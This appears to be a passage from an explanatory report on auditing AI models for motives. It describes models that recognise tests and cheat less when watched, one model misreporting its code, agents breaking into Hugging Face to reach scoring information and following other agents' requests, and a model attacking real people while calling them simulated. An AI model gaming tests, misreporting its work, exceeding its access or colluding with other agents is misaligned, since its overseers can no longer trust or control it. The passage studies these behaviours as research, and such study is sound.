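The last row uses roughly the investigator's average success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench*. At that rate, a negative result hardly changes the auditor's prior belief.

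Testing many candidate goals makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests ten goals that the model doesn't have, and each test has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 65%. For the same reason, a success is weaker evidence if the investigator made ten guesses than if they made only one.

Repeating the audit with a different test gives stronger evidence. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a model that fails both has a 77% chance of being affected. But errors are often not independent. Two tests that rely on the same simulated users will share any mistake in how those users give ratings. A model may also pass both because it recognises them as tests.

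### Models that recognise a test

The repair assistant might notice that the homeowners are simulated, and give accurate answers only to them. Every behavioural result would then describe how the assistant acts when it believes someone is checking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

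An auditor can vary whether a model believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a small experiment with two of Anthropic's models. The models worked on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. In one of two conditions, their instructions began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

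The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line might also work as a hint to behave well, even for a model that doesn't care whether it is being tested. An auditor could compare it with a line that asks for honest work but doesn't mention a test. If the behaviour changed only when the line mentioned a test, that would be better evidence that the model behaves differently under observation.

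If the line makes no difference, the model may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test without being told. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor needs situations that look real, such as transcripts of actual conversations in which the model has to give the next answer. Probes that detect whether the model represents "this is a test" could also help, if an intervention confirms that the model uses that information.

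Fable 5.2 also shows how an auditor can wrongly dismiss a correct alarm. An automatic grader marked some of its solutions as cheating, and peralice at first suspected that the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the code used different numbers from those the model had reported.

### Inferring a motive from records

After an incident, investigators often have only records of what a model did and wrote. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

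METR studied the motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour. AI analysts labelled every reason each agent gave for joining.

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their task, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
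| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts also assigned each agent a main motive. About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other attempts. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scoring.

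METR had another reason to favour the first motive. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one. As with Alice and her button, this inference depends on what the agents believed. The inference doesn't establish a final goal, because information about the scoring was a means to a passing score.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that each agent was pursuing a passing score for itself. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. They may have wanted to help, as some of them wrote. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, so the behaviour could be a trained habit. METR was not asked to investigate that possibility. Here too, the result depends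 on where the auditor draws the system's boundary, because a goal that fits the group doesn't explain well what some individual agents did.

The labels are uncertain. METR did not have time to inspect them in detail, and found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The analysts were also instances of a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had misled it.

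More fundamentally, METR could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. Records, like a MEG score, show which motives fit the behaviour, but not what the agents would have done in different circumstances. In a simulated copy of the incident, investigators could give the agents full information about the scoring at the start. If the agents then stopped pursuing the attack, that would support the motive METR thought most common, but if they continued, they must have had another motive.

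Researchers at UK AISI did rebuild a different incident in this way, in which an Anthropic model had tried to attack real people unconnected to its task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In the simulated versions, the model often reasoned that its targets were only part of the test, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. If it had sincerely believed this, its attacks would be little evidence of a willingness to harm anyone. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's written reasoning describes the situation as simulated.
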